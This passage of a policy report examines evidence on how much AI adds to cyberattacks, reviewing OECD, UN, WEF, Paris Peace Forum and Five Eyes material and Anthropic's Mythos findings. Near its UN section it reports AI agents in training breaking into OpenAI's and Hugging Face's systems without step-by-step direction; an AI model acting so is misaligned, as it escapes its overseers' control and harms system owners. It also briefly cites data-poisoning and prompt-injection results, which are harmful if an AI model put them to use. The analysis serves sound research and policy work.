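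CERT-EU tracks many attackers individually, so its data could support a rough version of that comparison. Suppose a group used to attack 20 organisations a year in two languages and took three days to get from the first break-in to stealing files. After first showing signs of using AI, it now attacks 60 a year in five languages and takes six hours. If similar groups with no signs of using AI had hardly changed, this would be much better evidence of uplift than any rise in the total. It would still not be proof, because the group may also have hired more people, and some comparison groups may be using AI unnoticed.

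Such comparisons would need a standard field for AI in every incident report, with at least four possible answers: confirmed, suspected, no sign found, and not examined. "Not examined" is the most important. Suppose investigators look for signs of AI in 200 of 1,000 intrusions and find them in 40. AI appears in 4% of all the intrusions if the other 800 count as "no", but in 20% of those examined. The true share could be higher or lower than either figure, especially if investigators mainly examined cases that looked suspicious. The report would also need to record the stage of the attack and the kind of evidence, so that analysts can give a developer's logs more weight than a tidy comment in a script.

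The EU could add this field to the incident reports that its NIS2 cybersecurity directive already requires. Essential and important organisations must report significant incidents within days and normally send a final report about a month later. The final report is the better place for the field because victims are busy restoring their systems in the first few days. The results would still vary with the investigators' skill, and Magenta notes that member states differ in how well they prepare for and respond to incidents.

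ENISA could measure whether attacks were getting faster, even when nobody can tell whether an attacker used AI, if incident reports included four dates: when the flaw became public, when a fix was available, when the attacker got in and when the victim noticed. The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, could supply some of these dates.

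The strongest evidence would come from combining the victim's records with the AI developer's. If a developer blocks an account that has attacked an identifiable organisation, it could be required to send the times and methods to that country's response team, which could compare them with the traces on the victim's network. Investigators would then know both what the attacker asked the model to do and whether it worked. This would not help with attackers who run an open-weight model on their own server, because the evidence would usually have to come from their computers, if the police seized them.

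## The OECD's incident monitor and scenarios, and the United Nations panel

The OECD and the United Nations have said little about how much AI adds to cyberattacks. The OECD runs a public database of AI incidents that includes hacking, but software compiles it from news stories, so its totals measure press coverage. A UN scientific panel published its first report in July 2026, and its evidence on cyberattacks comes mainly from Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. UN member states finished five years of talks on cybersecurity in 2025 without estimating AI's effect on attacks.

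### How the monitor works

ENISA and CERT-EU start with attacks and rarely find out whether AI played a part. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, formerly the AI Incidents Monitor, starts with news about AI and looks for harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process with five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
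2. A small AI model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models sort the individual articles. If the articles' labels differ from the event's, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
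5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

No person checks at any of these steps whether the event happened. The OECD says that it doesn't verify the information and that entries may contain errors. Each entry also carries a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

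The labels follow definitions that an OECD expert group published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or certain legal rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

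These definitions don't require AI to have made the attack worse. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to polish a phishing email, breaks into a freight company's network and encrypts its files. The attack could count as an AI incident because AI use indirectly led to harm to property, even if the gang's own clumsier email would have worked just as well.

### Four entries about hacking

*AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the 2026 Threat Hunting Report by the security company CrowdStrike. The entry names no victim and describes no particular attack. Its AI-written explanation says that attackers' actions "can lead to harm", which would make this a hazard, but then labels it an incident because of "realized harm". CrowdStrike's customers probably did suffer harm, but the monitor has counted one company's report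 about many intrusions as a single event. It could count a second company's report on the same intrusions, published a month later, as another event.

The OECD's incident monitor can also include forecasts. Its entry *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks*, labelled "hazard", combines five Chinese-language articles from December 2025. Two are the same story, published by different outlets, about the weak points of cyberdefence in 2026. A third is about hackers' tools evolving faster than defences, and a fourth reports a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed most human hackers. The fifth draws lessons from a theft of digital assets in which AI security tools failed to detect a phishing attack.

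The AI model labelled two of these articles as hazards, one as an incident and two as "complementary information", a category that doesn't appear in the published steps. The vote is a tie if that category counts; otherwise "hazard" wins by two to one, but only because one story appeared twice. The model's explanation for the "incident" label also refers to harm category "(e)", although the OECD's definition stops at (d).

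The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Military Integration Raise Security Concerns in Europe* describes Google's warning in May 2026 that a criminal group had used AI to find a new software vulnerability and create a tool to exploit it. The attack was stopped before it caused widespread damage, which suggests it was a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the model classified it as an incident on the grounds that the harm was real "or very close to it".

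Only two of the six articles in that entry are about Google's warning. Two are copies of a story about AI assistants for Iranian ministries, one is about cinema, and one is about European armies. The entry lists death among the types of harm, presumably because of the article on armies. Anyone who used the monitor to count deaths from AI-driven cyberattacks could therefore include a case in which nobody is known to have died.

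The summary of the fourth entry, the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts*, states that "no major AI-driven cyber incident has yet occurred". The OECD did not investigate whether this is true. The explanation below the summary says only that the article, which is about how insurers should assess the risk from models such as Anthropic's Mythos, doesn't report such an attack. The model that generated the summary seems to have treated the lack of a report as evidence that none had occurred.

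Four entries are too few to establish how often the monitor makes such mistakes, but they show that a total may combine company reports, forecasts, foiled attacks and articles about insurance. A researcher who wants to count attacks therefore has to read the entries.

### What a rising count would mean

The monitor adds articles to an entry for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably be recorded as a separate event. This works better for a car crash than for a spying campaign, where the victim may take months to discover the break-in and longer to learn that the attackers used AI. Suppose newspapers report a bank robbery by hackers in March, an AI company's account of the same hackers in June, and their trial in November. The monitor could count this as three events, and it would miss any theft that the victim kept quiet.

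The count also depends on the method. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and is relabelling earlier events to make them comparable. Its description of the current system gives the number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, or about 3,650 and 10,950 a year.

When it launched the monitor, the OECD called incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". It now describes them as a starting point, and plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit. Court rulings would be especially useful for cyberattacks because a court may have evidence from the attacker's computer.

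The OECD's February 2026 working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even as its number of stories rises. For example, if stories about AI-driven cyberattacks grew from 100 to 200 while all AI incident stories grew from 1,000 to 4,000, the cyber share would fall from 10% to 5%. Neither the story count nor the share measures how many attacks took place or how much AI helped the attackers.

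### OECD papers, blog posts and scenarios

OECD documents differ greatly in authority. Member governments adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. This statement of principles calls for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, but it doesn't assess the threat from hackers. Working papers present their authors' research and don't commit member governments. Blog posts on the OECD's AI site carry even less authority.

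One of these posts, the OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* (2026), has the fullest discussion of AI and digital security. According to its disclaimer, the opinions are solely the authors'. The post is mostly about attacks on AI systems, and it calls the evidence "uneven" on prompt injection, the misuse of AI agents, poisoned models and the security of tools connected to AI. Its three priorities are defences against reusable prompt injections, secure AI agents, and better detection of poisoned models.

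The post cites two results on data poisoning that imply very different amounts of work for an attacker. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University needed to manipulate 0.1% of the training data, which would be a million documents in a training set of a billion. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, so the first result is more worrying if it also holds for the largest models.

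On AI as a tool for attackers, the post mainly recommends that governments, companies and universities invest in ways to assess how frontier AI might speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities. It doesn't estimate how much AI has already sped it up.

The OECD has also published scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which the *International AI Safety Report* uses. They describe AI's general abilities and range from stalled to accelerating progress. To turn one into a forecast of cyberattacks, an analyst would also have to estimate who gets access to the models, how quickly criminals adopt them and how fast defenders repair their software. Two analysts could accept the same scenario and still disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain.

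The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, introduced in June 2025, are even less relevant to cyberattack and cyberdefence. They rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, problem solving and vision, using five-level scales. Hacking isn't one of the nine, so a model could become much better at writing exploits without moving up a level on any scale.

The OECD's membership and purpose explain much of this. It is an economic policy organisation and has no incident response team like CERT-EU's and no intelligence service. It is well placed to get governments to agree on the definitions needed to compare incidents across countries, but it depends on others for information about the incidents.

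### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, including two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

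The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that criminals have used AI to assist in cyberattacks and that AI "may" allow novices to carry them out. It describes AI's cyber skills as "rapidly growing" and useful to both attackers and defenders, but doesn't estimate how much harm AI has added or say which side will gain more. It says that countering malicious use will depend partly on how widely defenders adopt AI, especially in critical infrastructure.

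Most of the evidence is in a two-page box about frontier models:

| Software or test | What the panel reports | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine with two packets of data | A crash is not a break-in |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | A model found a 16-year-old flaw in code that automated tests had run 5 million times | The panel describes no exploit |
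| The Linux kernel, the core of most servers' software | A model wrote exploits that give an ordinary user full control | The flaws were already public, and the attacker needs an account on the machine |
| Firefox | Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 | The count shows what defenders repaired |
| CyberGym | The best models scored 83.1%, up from 66.6% for the previous generation | The test uses known flaws |

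The findings are strong evidence of capability, particularly the flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. They are also almost a year newer than much of the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report*. But the box's only sources for them are an announcement by Anthropic, whose model made most of the discoveries, and Mozilla's account of using the same model. Publication by the UN doesn't make this evidence independent. Mozilla is at least a user of the model, and its engineers had to decide whether each bug was real before they fixed it.

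The panel miscalculated the rise in Firefox fixes. It describes a "1,000% surge", which would mean 220 to 330 fixes a month. The rise from between 20 and 30 a month to 423 is an increase of roughly 1,300% to 2,000%. The panel's percentage understates the increase, so the monthly numbers are better to quote.

According to the panel, prompt injection got popular AI coding assistants to carry out an attacker's commands "up to 84%" of the time. That is the highest success rate, so the typical rate may be much lower.

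Agreement between the panel and the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the panel draws on the report. It lists the report twice in its references, under two web addresses, and takes the idea of an evidence dilemma from it. The panel also calls the OECD's monitor an independent incident database, without mentioning that the monitor's entries come from news stories.

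The panel lists seven examples of areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include AI's effect on jobs and the misuse of biology, but not cyberattacks. The list isn't meant to be complete, so the omission doesn't mean that the panel considers the cyber question settled. It is still odd, because five months earlier Bengio and colleagues could not establish AI's contribution to the harm from cyberattacks.

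The panel's mandate explains why it says little about cybersecurity. The preliminary report covers seven domains, from farming and health to child safety, and cybersecurity shares one of them with the environment. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters and asked for findings that don't prescribe policy. The cyber passages refer to criminals and "bad actors" but don't discuss state-linked groups, which other assessments describe as some of the most capable users of AI. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's forty members come from different fields and will find it easier to agree that AI helps both attackers and defenders than to agree on how much it helps them.

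The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Until then, the panel can publish shorter briefs.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in September 2026. It describes a real incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody directed the individual steps. The account relies on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

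Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of security and corporate oversight as a problem with the model's goals. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does say the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it calls the agents' behaviour the graver concern. The cause matters less for assessing what AI can do in an attack than the fact that agents got into a real company's systems without step-by-step human direction. The case provides no evidence about how much AI helps criminals.

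### The UN's talks on cybersecurity

UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) recounts how UN member states have discussed threats to computer systems since 1998. The latest round, a working group open to all member states, held 11 main sessions and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the final report notes that AI is expanding opportunities for development and that AI systems need to be safe and secure. The point about security concerns protecting AI and does not measure how much AI helps attackers.

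Some governments wanted to discuss the threat more fully. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes growing concern about the misuse of AI in the last session, and disagreement over whether the group's mandate covered cybercrime and disinformation. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* points out that the final report had to reflect a consensus. Governments that accuse one another of hacking can agree much more easily that AI should be secure than on which of them are using it for attacks, and against whom.

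The group's task was also to negotiate rules and build trust between states, which doesn't require an estimate of uplift. The UN discusses military uses of AI separately. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, records the Secretary-General's first report on the subject in 2025 and the General Assembly's decision to hold informal exchanges in 2026. This division makes it hard for the UN to assess AI-assisted hacking by states. The working group's diplomats could discuss state hacking but weren't there to measure AI's part in it, and the AI panel's scientists aren't allowed to examine AI for military purposes.

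## Two forum reports: defensive gains and missing evidence on misuse

Two forums that bring companies and governments together published white papers on AI and cybersecurity in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Empowering Defenders*, published in May, argues that AI can help defenders regain the advantage over attackers. Its best-known figures, savings of $1.9 million and 80 days per data breach, come from comparing different kinds of company, so they don't show how much of the savings came from AI. The Paris Peace Forum's July paper on attackers concludes that governments know much more about what AI models can do than about what happens when criminals and state-linked groups use them.

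### Why AI might favour defenders

The World Economic Forum accepts that attackers need only one way in, and that AI can help them find it faster. But it argues that defenders have information about their own organisation that outsiders lack. A bank, for example, knows which of its servers hold customer records and how its employees normally behave. If a scan finds 2,000 flaws, a model with this information can pick out the 20 that would let someone reach the customer records, while an attacker with the same model has to guess. The white paper cites a 2024 Google paper for this argument.

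The argument applies best to attackers who are still outside the bank's network. Once inside, an attacker can read network diagrams and internal emails too, and AI can summarise them in minutes. The bank also needs accurate records of its own systems, which many organisations lack.

In the World Economic Forum's press release *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), Akshay Joshi, who heads the organisation's cybersecurity centre, words the conclusion cautiously, saying that AI "has the potential to shift the balance towards defenders".

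The white paper's main examples are 20 case studies that partner organisations submitted, including these:

| Organisation | Use of AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Finds and repairs flaws in software | More than 100 critical flaws patched |
| Accenture | Checks its websites for weaknesses | Under one minute per site instead of 15, on more than 100,000 sites |
| Check Point | Investigates new threats | About an hour instead of three weeks |
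| Santander | Looks for manipulative wording in emails | Phishing detection at least 10% better |
| PETRONAS | Summarises incidents and suggests next steps | Response and resolution times 30–40% shorter |
| ING | Ranks alerts about possible data leaks | Analysts 20% more precise |

Most of the 20 cases report time or labour saved, and none gives the number of break-ins before and after. Faster work is a gain, but it doesn't show that fewer attacks succeed. All 20 are successes, and about half of the organisations that submitted them sell security products or advice.

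Some of the results are hard to interpret. Dubai's cybersecurity agency says its browser tool identifies malicious sites with more than 95% accuracy, but the case study doesn't give a false-alarm rate. If people visited a million pages, 1,000 of them malicious, and the tool classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would block 950 malicious pages and about 50,000 harmless ones.

No case study covers recovery after an attack, where the white paper finds that AI use is mostly at the idea stage. The paper also warns that staff who rely too heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that attackers could hijack a company's AI agents.

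The most serious objection is that these gains may go to large companies rather than to defenders in general. The white paper acknowledges that smaller firms, governments and charities adopt AI more slowly because they lack money, skills and good data. It replies that small firms have simpler systems, can decide faster, and can use the AI features in security products they already own. Those features would help a small firm with a recent email filter, but not a clinic whose software no longer gets updates.

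### Where the $1.9 million and 80 days come from

The white paper says that organisations using AI extensively in security cut the average cost of a breach by $1.9 million and shortened breaches by about 80 days. It cites IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data through 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

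Organisations that used "AI and automation" extensively had an average breach cost of $3.62 million, compared with $5.52 million for those that used neither. They took 204 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 284. They were 59 days faster at identifying it and 21 days faster at containing it. The category also includes automation that may involve no AI, such as a script that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. The World Economic Forum's press release describes the difference in average cost as savings of "up to" $1.9 million, but a difference between averages is not a maximum.

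The study shows a difference between kinds of organisation but doesn't establish that AI caused it. A bank that buys advanced AI tools probably also has a larger security team, newer systems and a rehearsed emergency plan. Any of these could make a breach cheaper. IBM calls the result a correlation but credits AI with the savings in other passages.

IBM's other comparisons show how much these advantages overlap:

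| Comparison | Difference in average breach cost |
|---|---|
| Extensive use of AI and automation, or none | $1.90 million |
| Little or no shortage of security staff, or a severe one | $1.57 million |
| Security built into software development, or little of it | $1.13 million |
| Central system for analysing security records, or little use of one | $0.92 million |

The four differences add up to $5.52 million, which equals the average cost of a breach at an organisation without AI or automation. If each were a separate effect, breaches at an organisation with all four advantages would cost nothing. The comparisons must therefore partly measure the same thing, probably how well an organisation runs its security.

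IBM also reports smaller cost differences for AI. Organisations that made heavy use of insights from AI and machine learning had costs $1.05 million below those that made little or no use of them. In an analysis comparing single factors with the global average, the same insights lowered the cost by about $224,000. These figures measure different things, so the smallest doesn't correct the largest, but a reader who sees only the $1.9 million figure gets the most favourable one.

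The report's limitations section says that the sample was not scientific, that margins of error cannot be applied to it, and that nobody can determine how far omitted factors explain the results. Only 51% of the breaches came from malicious attacks and the rest from human error or IT failures, so the savings are weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders.

AI could plausibly reduce costs by spotting breaches earlier, as breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $1.14 million less on average than longer ones. That difference is still well short of $1.9 million. The study could also understate AI's value, because it covers only organisations that suffered a breach and misses any breach that AI prevented.

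IBM credits AI-powered defences with the fall in the global average cost of a data breach from $4.88 million to $4.44 million between the 2024 and 2025 editions. But the share of organisations using neither AI nor automation fell only from 33% to 28%, and the share using them extensively rose by one percentage point. Even if AI caused the entire cost gap between organisations that use these tools and those that don't, this increase in use would have lowered the average by only about $70,000.

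Later figures have the same weakness. IBM (2026) again found savings of almost $2 million, although the global average had risen to $4.99 million. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the new time difference as 65 days. For the UK part of the 2025 sample, which contained only about 48 organisations, IBM reported a difference of 42 days. Repeating the comparison with new organisations shows that the correlation persists, but not what causes it. A large company could better test whether AI causes the difference by giving an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its subsidiaries and comparing how quickly the two groups detect simulated attacks.

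### What 94% of respondents said, and who wrote the reports

The press release also says that 94% of cyber leaders identify AI as a defining force. The figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which surveyed 804 executives, academics, officials and others in August and September 2025. The survey asked which technologies would most significantly affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months, and respondents could choose up to three of seven options. They chose about 2.5 on average, so someone who thought cloud computing would matter most could still be among the 94%. The AI option covered both attack and defence, so the figure doesn't show whether respondents expected AI to help or harm defenders.

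*Empowering Defenders* has seven lead authors, of whom four work for the consulting firm KPMG and three for the World Economic Forum. KPMG sells cybersecurity advice and supplied one of the case studies. Another consulting firm, Accenture, co-wrote the *Outlook* and also supplied a case study. IBM sponsored the breach study, submitted a case study and is one of six partners of the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity centre, along with Accenture, Aramco, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Salesforce. *Empowering Defenders* doesn't name a funder. These interests are a reason to want evidence from organisations that gain nothing when companies buy more AI, though they don't make the results false.

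### The missing evidence on attackers

IBM's figures on attackers show how uncertain the evidence of misuse is. IBM says that one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study were "AI-enabled", a 56% increase, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. But the 2025 report gives the 16% as a share of all data breaches, only about half of which were malicious. If that description is accurate, the earlier figure would be about 31% of malicious breaches, and the share would have fallen. IBM may have described the earlier figure loosely. Either way, both figures rely on victims' judgement of whether an attacker used AI.

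In a white paper, the Paris Peace Forum argues that governments should now assume that attackers use AI, and should find out how much capability it adds and what damage it causes. Most work over the past three years has gone into testing models before release, and these tests miss much of what happens in real attacks. The forum also warns that AI's cyber skills change within weeks, while international negotiations take years.

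Its summary calls attackers' advantage "structural". Attackers can experiment without worrying about the law or their reputation, while defenders have to schedule updates, report incidents to regulators and work with an incomplete view of each attack. A later passage says more cautiously that attackers face fewer constraints in the short term, some practitioners expect defenders to gain more in the long term, and the outcome is "unsettled". So the summary's claim is best read as a judgement about the present.

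The paper's account of the threat relies heavily on security companies. It cites CrowdStrike for an 89% rise in AI-enabled operations in 2025, and Palo Alto Networks for a median of 72 minutes between break-in and data theft in the fastest intrusions. There is no agreed standard for marking incidents as AI-related, so better detection or a broader definition could explain part of the 89% rise. The 72-minute median can be measured without identifying AI use, but it doesn't show that AI made the attackers faster.

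### Five kinds of evidence

The white paper launched a project called INTAiC, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace, which the Paris Peace Forum leads with the General Purpose AI Policy Lab. It proposes to combine five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse seen by AI developers | Malicious requests, automated abuse, attempts to bypass safeguards | Rarely shows whether an attack worked |
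| Traces of attacks | Malware that AI has altered, speed and success of automated phishing | Analysts often can't tell whether attackers used AI |
| Data on vulnerabilities | Daily estimates of which flaws attackers will exploit, time between a fix and an exploit | Attackers may get faster for other reasons |
| Underground markets | Prices of malicious AI models, hacking tools and stolen access | Adverts don't show that a product works |
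| Harm by sector | Anonymised incidents, effects on hospitals, charities and local governments | The harm may have nothing to do with AI |

Market prices are a promising source of evidence because analysts don't have to identify AI use in a particular attack. If AI made it much easier to break into companies, the price of stolen access should fall as supply grew. Prices could also fall because buyers lost interest or sellers offered access to poorer companies, so analysts would need to compare prices for similar victims over time.

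### Who would share what, and what stands in the way

INTAiC asks AI developers, security companies, researchers, charities and public agencies to contribute analysis they have published or choose to share. Contributors keep control of their data. The project would combine the material in a yearly *AI-Cyber Threat Index*, which the Paris Peace Forum planned to launch at its meeting on 10–11 November 2026. The project would also brief governments, AI safety institutes and bodies such as the G7, G20 and UN. A United Nations transcript records an early event of this kind, a roundtable with the French foreign ministry during the first plenary of the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity.

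The white paper's contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft, INTERPOL, several security companies and the French foreign ministry. Three of them, from Microsoft, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity, also contributed to *Empowering Defenders*. Heavy reliance on companies is a wider problem. CyberScoop reported concerns that US agencies depended too much on AI companies to explain the technology and its possible threats.

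The white paper identifies several obstacles to sharing:

- Organisations record events in different formats and over different periods, and laws and secrecy rules differ between countries.
- Police have to protect investigations, personal data and their own methods, as INTERPOL points out in its contribution.
- Attackers are moving towards open-weight models, whose developers have little misuse data to share.
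- Many large companies hardly monitor AI use on their own systems, according to Gérôme Billois of the consulting firm Wavestone.

Funding is also short. In a companion paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that for every $400 spent each year on making AI more capable, philanthropy spends about $1 on safety and security research. Almost none of that $1 goes to research on AI and cybersecurity.

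One objection to the white paper's priorities is that evidence of misuse comes only after someone has been attacked, whereas a test can give warning beforehand. The Paris Peace Forum replies that INTAiC also studies models' capabilities before release, and that each kind of evidence strengthens the other. This is a good answer as long as governments don't wait for proof of misuse before acting on a worrying test result.

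Measuring how much AI adds to attacks is harder, and the five kinds of evidence may not be enough. The white paper says the index will assess this, but also that even combined records may not show whether AI improved a phishing campaign or sped up an exploit. It says trends across many attacks are more useful than a verdict on any single one. But trends alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of other causes.

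Analysts would learn more by matching AI developers' records with those of security companies, but INTAiC's rules make this difficult. Suppose a developer reports 5,000 blocked accounts and a security company reports 300 intrusions. Nobody can tell from these totals whether the blocked users carried out any of the intrusions, or whether their attacks slowed after they were blocked. Finding out would require matching individual accounts with individual attacks, but companies are more willing to take part if they can keep those records private.

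## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. On 22 June, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned business leaders that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence within months. The agency heads cited no evidence. Several news outlets reported more specific predictions than the agencies had made. AI models improved quickly after that, but by November experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

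### Claude Mythos Preview

The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They included the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg that the UN panel later cited.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran the search. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies then each studied one file, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost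 less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model's skill at writing exploits was a bigger change. Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had since fixed only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model could help beginners a great deal, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how often it failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

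Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes (short codes computed from a document) of some findings so they could later prove what they had known in April. Their count of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but Anthropic sends its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 may not be typical. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed public test results and found that the model was a real advance, as did AISI in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

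Anthropic let 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they had from fuzzing, but thought attackers might gain first if AI companies released such models carelessly.

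A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. But some people with no stake in the product agreed with the decision, including the software developer Simon Willison in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

In June Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a restricted version of its newer model Mythos 5. Days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, The Straits Times reported in *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

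### What the agencies wrote

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), by the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, is a three-page statement addressed to boards and executives. Stephanie Crowe of Australia, Rajiv Gupta of Canada, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand and Richard Horne of the UK signed it as heads of their countries' cybersecurity centres. David Imbordino of the National Security Agency and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, signed for the United States. All the signatories except Andersen work for agencies that also intercept foreign communications.

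The statement doesn't mention any specific model, but Reuters (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, connected it to officials' growing concern about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The connection is plausible because four days earlier New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), had issued guidance on handling the vulnerabilities that frontier models were discovering.

The agencies' main claims leave a lot open:

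| Subject | Wording | What the agencies don't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" | By how much |
| Skill | AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" | Which attackers, and for which tasks |
| Time to react | AI is "shrinking the window between vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | How long the window was, and is now |
| Future models | They "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" | Whose expectations, and of what |
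| Timescale | "not years, it is months" | How many months, and until what happens |
| Defence | AI "will help us improve cyber defence over time" | How soon, and whether defenders will gain more than attackers |

The timescale follows the sentence about future models, so it most naturally refers to the transformation of attack and defence. The agencies use "months" again near the end, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This is a much weaker claim, because one new model can make a company's assumptions outdated even if no criminal has used it yet.

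The agencies describe a threat that is growing now and defences that will improve over time, which suggests that attackers may gain first, though the agencies don't say so directly. They urge defenders to start using AI immediately to find flaws, improve software, spot unusual behaviour and respond faster, but give no example of a defender who has done this successfully. At the time, the US order had left defenders in all five countries without Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic's other models were still available.

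The statement asks leaders to understand their risks, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and money, and keep up with new guidance. It also lists five practical steps:

- Disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
- Limit who can get into critical systems, and check their identity properly.
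- Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new, so it is useful even if their forecast is wrong. A freight company that rehearses its response to ransomware benefits even if AI stops improving. The timescale matters mainly for deciding what to do first. A hospital can't replace all its old scanners in a few months, but it can take them off the internet. Faster updates also carry a risk, because an untested update may stop a machine from working.

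### The evidence behind the warning

The statement contains no footnotes, figures or cases, and it doesn't use a defined probability scale. The agencies use the word "anticipated", which isn't on the British yardstick, and give no confidence rating. They present most of their claims about the present as facts.

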